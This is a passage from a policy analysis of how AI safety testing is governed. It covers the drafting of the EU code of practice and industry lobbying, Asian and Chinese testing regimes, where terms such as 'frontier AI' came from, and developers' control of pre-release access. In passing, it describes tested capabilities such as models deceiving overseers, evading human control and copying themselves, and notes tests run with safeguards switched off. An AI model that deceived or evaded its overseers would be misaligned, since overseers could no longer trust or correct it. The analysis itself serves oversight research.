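Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

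The Act does not name any benchmark or set any passing score. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The legal duties apply whether or not they sign.

The definition of systemic risk became important later. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and have a significant impact, for example on public health, safety or fundamental rights. On a strict reading, this excludes any danger that a weak model poses to the same degree.

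The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a drafting process that began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The AI Office chose thirteen outside experts, who led four working groups and wrote the text. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three, whose work became the Safety and Security chapter, handled risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Their chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

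All participants could comment in meetings or in writing. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that developers were the code's "main addressees".

### How the drafts changed

The table compares the versions on two points: the risks every signatory had to assess, and testing by outsiders before a model's release.

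| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Independent experts assess risks and safeguards |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber attacks, weapons, loss of human oversight (now including AI research), manipulation, discrimination | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to test it |
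| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Only for systemic risks the developer has identified |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four, plus a duty to look for others | Required, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also called for outsiders to validate key results, especially for the most severe risks. According to the chairs' notes to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the work would be onerous, and that it could turn into a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted outside testing to be compulsory.

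The chairs then narrowed the requirement. A developer could skip outside biology tests if its new model was no better at biology than one already on sale, but would still need an outside assessor for hacking risk if the model was much better at hacking. Developers could also reject an assessor's recommendations, as long as they recorded the disagreement. These changes were a real concession to developers, but the chairs made them openly and explained them.

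Industry then sought further changes. Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register object to the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* opposes mandatory third-party risk assessment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access after release, and suggests relying on alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws. The final code keeps outside evaluation before release as the normal rule, and also has developers give some evaluators free access afterwards, which suggests that industry did not control the drafting.

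It did better on measurable targets. The second draft contained provisional performance indicators, such as giving outside assessors access within 30 days of a request. Both lobby papers criticized them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped all of them, with the explanation that the chairs had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

### Why did discrimination come off the list?

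The most serious evidence of developers' influence concerns discrimination. It comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, published on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and rely partly on anonymous insiders, but they had documents on this point.

Google and Microsoft had each sent papers to EU governments asking, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list of risks. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a developer then had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

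The change also affected outside testing. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) notes that the third draft's commitment on outside assessment applied only to systemic risks that developers had identified themselves. A developer that did not identify discrimination as a systemic risk would not need outside testing for it.

This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything in the British or US record. It includes a published starting point, a written request from two companies, and a change in the direction they wanted. But there is no evidence that the request caused the change, which has at least two other possible causes.

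One explanation is that the Act defines these risks as "specific to" a model's high-impact capabilities, and a more capable model isn't obviously more biased than a weaker one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by requiring that those capabilities cause the risk, and points out that the Act's recitals give harmful bias as an example of a risk from these models. The legal argument also doesn't explain the timing, since the chairs worked from the same definition in December and kept discrimination on the list.

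The other is politics. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month before the third draft, EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and US vice president JD Vance attacked EU regulation. A letter from the US government criticising the code arrived in late April, too late to have affected that draft.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters' own reason was that developers cannot know all the ways other companies will use a model, so those companies should be responsible for uses that infringe human rights. One of the lobby papers had similarly argued that the list should contain only risks a developer can reduce in the model itself. But the chairs had already made a similar point in December, when one of their criteria was whether a risk was "assessable at the level of model providers".

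Lobbying probably contributed to the change, given the identical wording and the timing. The published record cannot show how much, though the chairs' correspondence from January to March 2025 might.

Civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested against the third draft. The final code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. According to IAPP, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said that developers "obtained important concessions" but that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

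### Did developers have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory also objects to how the Commission ran the process. The reported list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations were not invited, and insiders said they never received the promised minutes. Participants in the general meetings submitted questions in advance, voted on them and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

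A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the process, in which developers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission could more plausibly have argued that the extra channel was justified because developers know their models best and had to decide whether to sign.

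Other participants heavily outnumbered developers, as Google told the Commission in January 2025, but a seat in a small workshop gave much more influence than a place in a meeting of hundreds. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive but complained about its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded. Both the speed and the technical demands favour organisations with large policy teams.

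Access seems to have become more unequal near the end of the process. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accuse the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access at that stage. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* describes workshops planned for 2–3 July 2025 as a last attempt to persuade companies to sign.

Developers had some leverage because the code needed their signatures, even though the law behind it is binding. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign it, so the drafters wanted to give them enough to get them to sign. This willingness to compromise seems to have come more from the need for voluntary cooperation than from officials adopting the industry's outlook.

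Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works with several AI developers. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A slanted summary could have influenced the text, but the campaigners do not identify one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

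### What the code leaves to developers

Lobbying was mostly about which risks to list and much less about which tests to use. Developers choose the tests, provided these are rigorous enough. They also define their own levels of risk and decide which level is unacceptable. One check proposed in the second draft was whether a company's safety framework was as rigorous as other companies'. If every company had set its thresholds too high, they could all have passed.

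The AI Office can correct for this by running its own evaluations, and in 2025 it announced a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance with them. Four of the tender's six lots matched the code's compulsory risks, a fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks and the sixth was for software to test agents. The fifth could include discrimination, so the office's own testing could go beyond the list that developers lobbied over.

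### Singapore and Japan

Neither Singapore nor Japan has copied the leading US developers' lists of catastrophic risks. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which Japan's institute published in September 2024, lists ten things to evaluate, including fairness, privacy, explainability and data quality. It builds on the Japanese government's guidelines for business.

Singapore pays particular attention to the applications that companies build with AI models. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that most research has looked at models, while the public uses applications. Singapore's testing guide also ties the choice of measure to an application's purpose. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 20 of them are suitable, and an AI tool picks ten, nine of whom are suitable. The tool's precision (the share of its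 picks who are suitable) is 90%, but its recall (the share of suitable people it finds) is 45%, so the employer has to decide which measure matters more.

Testing applications could suit the companies that make the models, since it moves some of the testing to their customers. In Europe, industry lobbied for much the same division of labour. But Singapore has its own reason to focus on applications, because many more companies there use advanced models than build them.

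Both countries have helped lead joint tests in the international network of institutes. In one exercise led by Singapore, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Humans and an AI model both marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI marker. A government that relied on automatic marking alone could therefore have misjudged safety in its own language.

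That design does not seem to reflect developers' preferences. Developers face lawsuits over intellectual property, and none of the three leading companies' safety policies treats it as a trigger for safeguards. The institutes also did not need permission to test open-weight models.

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes another exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan. It tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, using tasks from public benchmarks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and did not set out to rank models. Their use of public benchmarks fits the explanation that governments and developers draw on the same published research.

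### The network's guide to choosing tests

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, but the US clearly influenced the guide, which relies throughout on NIST's draft advice about benchmarks.

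The members had reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025. NIST says that industry representatives attended and that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. NIST also says that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", so CAISI, like the developers, had an interest in the outcome.

Like NIST's draft, the guide tells evaluators to settle their purpose before they survey public benchmarks. It says they should check how well each benchmark fits that purpose, whether models have already reached the top of the scale, how likely contamination is, and whether others have published results on it. Published results make new scores easier to interpret, but this criterion favours well-known tests, including those that developers already report.

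The network also acknowledges that deciding to mark answers automatically biases evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, even if those are not the ones they care about. The guide itself covers only automated tests and leaves out uplift studies, safeguard tests and most work on agents.

The guide recommends dividing the questions into three sets to stop evaluators from tuning a test until they get the result they want. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves, 150 to adjust the prompts and settings, and the remaining 46 for the final score.

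The guide advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, or with other published evaluations, and to investigate large differences, because a model can perform badly when it is set up wrongly. This is sensible, but it may give developers' figures too much weight. Evaluators become more likely to find mistakes that make their scores differ from the developer's than mistakes that make them match.

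The early check is also weak because the guide suggests using only two to five questions. If a developer reports 75% accuracy and a fault has cut the model's accuracy to 50%, the model will still get at least three out of five questions right half the time.

The guide's 27 references give some idea of where its methods come from. About a dozen are by the member governments or their institutes, two are by METR, and one is by RAND, a US research organisation. Most of the others are academic papers. None is a developer's safety policy or system card (the report a developer publishes with a model).

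However, at least four of the papers have authors who worked for AI developers. Microsoft researchers, including Hanna Wallach, co-wrote three papers on borrowing measurement methods from the social sciences. A fourth has authors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. So developers' ideas reached the guide, but the papers argue for more careful definitions and better evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. A company that wanted an easy test would gain little from that, so expertise explains the papers' influence better than capture does.

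### Do Chinese evaluators choose the same tests?

China is not a member of the network, and US developers have little chance of lobbying Chinese officials. If Chinese evaluators had chosen much the same tests, this would suggest that the similarities come from the science, but only some of the Chinese tests are similar.

China's compulsory measures are very different from the voluntary ones. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which applies to services offered to the public. It lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions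 it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

These requirements follow the Chinese government's priorities and are more specific than anything in the EU code. One of the five groups is discrimination, which Chinese regulators evidently thought companies could test for, though they regulate finished services and the EU code regulates the underlying models.

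China's newer work on frontier AI looks much more like Western work. The same committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 covers the risks of cyber attacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers hacking, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control, and uses "yellow lines" and "red lines" that work much like Western companies' capability thresholds.

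This similarity is evidence against the idea that governments test for these risks only because US companies pressed them to. It is weaker evidence that Chinese researchers reached the list independently, because they read the same academic papers as everyone else, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own frameworks at least a year before the Shanghai framework. The Shanghai laboratory also builds AI models, so a developer helped write this list too.

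## Where did the official risk vocabulary come from, and who changed it?

The phrase "frontier AI" appears in the titles of the Shanghai laboratory's framework, official papers in Britain and a law in California. Hardly any government used it before 2023. The dates on these documents make it possible to check whether officials took each term from AI companies.

The choice of words has practical effects. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It cites Murdick and others, who found that the definition of "AI research" affects which country seems to be ahead. In another study it cites, policymakers tended to define AI by comparison with humans, while AI researchers more often defined it by its technical functions. That study's researchers suspected that defining AI by comparison with humans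 makes policy focus more on future threats.

### How "frontier AI" became official

People in the field were already talking about "the frontier" in the first half of 2023. In May, OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting how fast AI capability "at the frontier" could grow each year. On 7 June, the British government announced a summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". It is unclear who first used the term "frontier AI", but an influential definition came a month later.

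In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Stanford researchers had coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it for a wider class of models.

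Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations. Four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Two of the three main contributors, whom the paper credits with writing, research, convening and setting its direction, were at OpenAI. They were Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of UK AISI. The third, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit.

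The authors wanted more regulation than either Britain or the United States has adopted. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and they considered giving a regulator power to punish companies or to license frontier models. Licences can keep out new rivals, as Stigler argued, so an established company might have spread the term "frontier" in the hope of getting them. If any company did, it failed, because both governments adopted the term without the licences.

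On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum on "frontier AI safety". Five days later, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded one. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies' joint announcement, lists "advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks" among the forum's tasks. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. That may be right, but the forum also closely matched what the companies had just promised the White House.

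In September 2023 the British government changed the name of its new testing body from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The change replaced "foundation model", a term from Stanford, with "frontier", which four companies had just put in the name of their trade body.

The government then needed a definition of frontier AI for the Bletchley summit, and published one very close to the Forum's. The Forum had defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can "perform a wide variety of tasks". The government's definition covered models that can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Neither mentions danger, which is central to the definition in the July paper.

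Shared wording like this is much better evidence of borrowing than an interest in the same risks. Read strictly, though, the Forum's definition covers only models better than any that already exist. British officials added "match or", which brought in the best models already on sale. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed in November, also brought in specialised AI systems with harmful abilities, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out. So British officials probably borrowed the companies' sentence, but they and their foreign counterparts then made it cover more of what companies build.

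The United States chose a different term. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a category called the "dual-use foundation model", which combined the Stanford term with one from export controls. Part of the order's definition almost certainly came from the July paper or from a source that the order and the paper shared.

Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyber attacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". Biden's order left out disinformation and gave three examples: helping non-experts with weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrase about deception is unusual enough that the match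 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the term "dual-use foundation model" lost its main legal use. "Frontier" stayed in official use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York followed with its own law on frontier models, and Trump's order of June 2026 introduced the term "covered frontier model".

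Writers can now cite governments for this vocabulary. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, lists duties that a regulator might impose on developers. It cites both the July 2023 paper and the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published three months later. A reader might take the two citations for independent support.

### Where the other terms came from

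The table lists early uses of each term in its present sense. Many of the terms are made of ordinary words, so someone may have used them earlier.

| Term | Early use | Who used it | Early official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | July 2023, in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues | Company staff with academics and non-profits | White House commitments, July 2023, and the British taskforce, September 2023 |
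| Dangerous capabilities | March 2023, about tests of GPT-4 and Claude | ARC Evals, a non-profit | British discussion paper, October 2023 |
| Capability threshold | September 2023 for the idea, October 2024 for the phrase as a heading | Anthropic | British guidance, October 2023, as part of "responsible capability scaling" |
| Loss of control | March 2023, in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | British discussion paper, October 2023 |
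| Dual-use foundation model | October 2023 | The US government | The same order |
| Systemic risk, applied to AI models | December 2023, in the political agreement on the AI Act | EU lawmakers | The same agreement |
| Super Intelligence, as a name for all AI | September 2026 | President Trump | His speech to the United Nations |

ARC Evals, now METR, called its early tests "dangerous capability evaluations". The phrase became much better known through *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023). A team led from Google DeepMind wrote the paper with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. They listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including a model's ability to hack, deceive, manipulate, acquire weapons and copy itself to other computers. They also distinguished these tests from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model would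 use such capabilities to do harm.

Seven of the paper's 21 authors also helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* two months later. Largely the same people wrote the university and company research, so it is hard to tell whether the official risk vocabulary came from shared academic sources or from company influence.

The phrase also affects what evaluators look for. It treats danger as something a model can do, so it suits a test of whether a model can break into a network. It is much less suited to harms that depend on how a model is used, as when a bank screens customers with an ordinary model and turns down the wrong ones.

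Thresholds are the clearest example of official vocabulary borrowed from a single company. Less than six weeks after Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, *Emerging Processes* put "responsible capability scaling" first in its list of good practices. METR was promoting similar policies at the time. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for the summit, so Anthropic's competitors ended up explaining their work under a heading adapted from the name of Anthropic's policy.

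"Loss of control" has a different history. Philosophers and computer scientists had worried for decades about whether people could control very intelligent machines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked in an open letter whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". By October the phrase was in the British discussion paper. In their early safety policies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly preferred "autonomy", a milder word for an ability that customers might want. If governments had simply copied the companies, they would probably have used "autonomy" too.

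"Systemic risk" came from financial regulation, where it usually means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The EU extended the term in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms to assess their systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights such as the right not to suffer discrimination. This earlier use gave the drafters of the AI code no reason to take discrimination off the compulsory list.

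### Should governments say "frontier AI" at all?

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argues against the term "frontier AI" because "frontier" carries a colonial idea of progress. American settlers used the word for land that they treated as empty and free to take, although people already lived there. Some writers and artists would say that AI companies also treated their work as free to take when they used it as training data.

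She also objects that the term turns attention towards hypothetical dangers and away from harms that AI already causes. That is a fair description of the original definition, which largely covered models that nobody had built. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They also said that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, but as a separate task.

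The second objection has weakened since then. Models have now completed simulated attacks on company networks and hacked real organisations during tests, so at least one of the hypothetical dangers is now real. The objection still holds for subjects such as discrimination, which can do as much harm in a cheap model as in the best one.

The best reason to keep the term "frontier AI" is that regulators need a name for the few models that worry them. Without one, a rule written for the most powerful models could also apply to a spam filter. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the term very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance shouldn't deal only with those models. Consumer Federation of America (2025) supports narrower terms in general, because a chatbot for children and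 an algorithm that sets prices need different rules, and calling both "AI" hides this.

This is a good argument for having a separate category, but it does little to justify the metaphor. The EU's term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" serves the same purpose without one.

A more practical problem is that the best models keep improving. Suppose the best model of 2026 can take over a poorly defended company network, and two years later a much cheaper model can do the same but is nowhere near the best. The cheaper model is still frontier AI under the July 2023 paper's definition because it is dangerous, but not under the British definition, because better models exist. Under the Californian definition, the answer depends on how much computing went into its training. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law.

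*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this kind of mismatch "governance misspecification". One of its examples is the US export rules of the 1990s, which initially defined a high-performance computer as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation and said it wasn't their role to decide exactly which models the rules should cover.

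### How "safety" became "security"

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. The timing suggests ministers wanted a word Washington would like, although Kyle presented the change as a way to focus on crime and national security.

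The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Anthropic said it would keep working closely with the institute, using its new name, so it accepted the change and presumably knew about it in advance. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer asked for the change.

The US government changed the wording of its official agreements before it renamed its AI Safety Institute. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had sent a new agreement to members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that help NIST with measurement. The earlier version had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members should bring. The new one omitted all three and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Several leading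 developers belonged to the consortium, so they received the instruction too.

That month, the government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In response, OpenAI suggested a single "front door" to the federal government for American AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, while Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute. Neither company raised the word "safety" as an issue.

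In June, Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes his reason, that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The explanation is odd because he also said the centre would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. FedScoop found that the centre's main role seemed largely unchanged, including its job as industry's main contact in the government. OpenAI therefore got something close to the front door to government it wanted, but the old institute had already done that job.

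Some advocates of AI oversight were also content. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the non-profit's president, Brad Carson, praises the centre's focus on security flaws and on risks from both American and foreign models. He may have been relieved that the office still existed, since losing the word "safety" was a minor concern for people who wanted the tests to continue.

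The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for almost another year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, when it had about 280 members. NIST attributed the change to a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan. "AI fairness" had disappeared from the members' agreement, but one of the consortium's six new task groups works on a closely related subject, the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. Another covers chemical and biological security. The task groups are therefore a better guide than the name to what the consortium planned to measure.

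By December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had changed its name too. Its British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name includes "measurement", "evaluation" and "science", but not "safety" or "security". Governments that disagree about the purpose of testing can still all describe their work as measurement.

### "Adversary AI" and "CCP narratives"

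CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, used more openly political language. Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading "CCP narratives" more often than American models did. CCP is Washington's abbreviation for the Chinese Communist Party, which uses CPC in English.

"Adversary" refers to the country a model comes from, so the label doesn't depend on test results. GLM-5.2, for example, did well on CAISI's hijacking tests but still counts as an adversary's model. NIST has made this language part of CAISI's permanent duties, which include assessing "adversary SI systems" and "malign foreign influence". CAISI is also supposed to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", an unusual aim for an office that wants other countries to trust its measurements.

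At least one American developer, OpenAI, had used similar language earlier that year. In its comments on the Action Plan, it contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to use this language, because DeepSeek was a competitor and OpenAI wanted restrictions on Chinese models.

But politicians were using this vocabulary, including the term "CCP", before OpenAI did. The House of Representatives set up a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, two years before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. OpenAI most likely adopted Washington's vocabulary because it helped the company's case, which may in turn have encouraged officials to apply it to AI models.

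### "Super Intelligence"

In June 2026, the title of Trump's order on the classified benchmark, as printed in the Federal Register, still contained the words "Artificial Intelligence". On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He called "superintelligence" much more accurate and said it sounded better.

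A week later, after a lunch with technology executives, he signed Executive Order 14434, which made the change official. It covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full and describes the change of term as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. That explanation fits Trump's remark that the new term sounds better.

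The order changed the name from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", but for now both terms have the same legal meaning. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, they refer to a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This definition covers a program that predicts whether a train will be late.

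That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the adviser must consider whether to expand or replace the existing legal definition, and that the White House doesn't have to publish the proposal. Depending on its scope, a new definition could take some products outside current laws or bring more in. Developers would have a much stronger interest in that wording than in the name itself.

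Trump has talked as though private companies must use the term too, but the order does not require them to. Arnold & Porter note that on 8 October he described people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a 28 November post in which he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The commission regulates what listed companies tell investors, so such a rule might apply to their financial reports.

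AI companies had done a lot to make the word "superintelligence" familiar. OpenAI published an article on governing superintelligence in May 2023, and Meta named its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. The companies mostly used the word for AI they hoped to build, whereas Trump applied it to all the AI products already on sale.

The companies' reactions to the order suggest that they had not asked for it. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI and that Nvidia's Huang embraced the term "super intelligence", but that the companies have no explicit agreement to use it. On earnings calls about a month later, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few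 tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

Sam Altman called the new term, "super intelligence", more accurate but refused to rename OpenAI, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026). He also doubted that the term would make the technology less frightening to people. Business Today's *Trump Administration’s new website shifts AI narrative to ‘Super Intelligence’* reported mixed reactions across the industry when the government launched its site SI.gov.

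The change may still help developers by depriving their critics of a clear word for what they fear most, though no developer seems to have asked for this. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objects that the older meaning of "superintelligence" implied something people might be unable to control. In October 2025, many researchers and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Under the government's new definition, that sounds like a ban on all AI, including the program that predicts late trains.

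"Frontier" has so far survived this change too. On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Officials probably still needed a word for the most advanced models, because "Super Intelligence" now applied to everything.

NIST changed its wording quickly. By 12 October Reuters was calling the US centre CAISSI, and NIST now lists a guide from the centre on incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". Mondaq warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. The centre's foreign partners have not adopted the new wording. The British institute and the international network still have "AI" in their names, so the next joint report will have to use both vocabularies or find wording that all sides accept.

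## Does voluntary access give developers a say in testing and publication?

Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets an outside evaluator use an unreleased model. Neither the British nor the American institute can demand this access, so a developer can refuse or set conditions. The terms are mostly private, unlike official and company definitions, which anyone can compare.

### What an evaluator has to ask for

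An evaluator can't test a model until the developer provides access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given the British institute an unreleased model. Within two months of that report, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

The time a developer allows for testing matters almost as much. UK AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so a developer that hands over a model five working days before launch rules out an uplift study, even if nobody discussed which tests to run. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have demanded very fast results from outside evaluators and limited what those evaluators could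 learn about a model.

An evaluator also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Suppose a model can solve 24 of 40 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block half of the tasks, easy and hard alike. It will score about 12. Anyone who later gets around the safeguards will have a model that can solve 24.

American developers often help government bodies test their models. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, the most capable of them gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. With the safeguards on, the American models would presumably have refused many of the tasks, so the companies' cooperation made their products look more dangerous.

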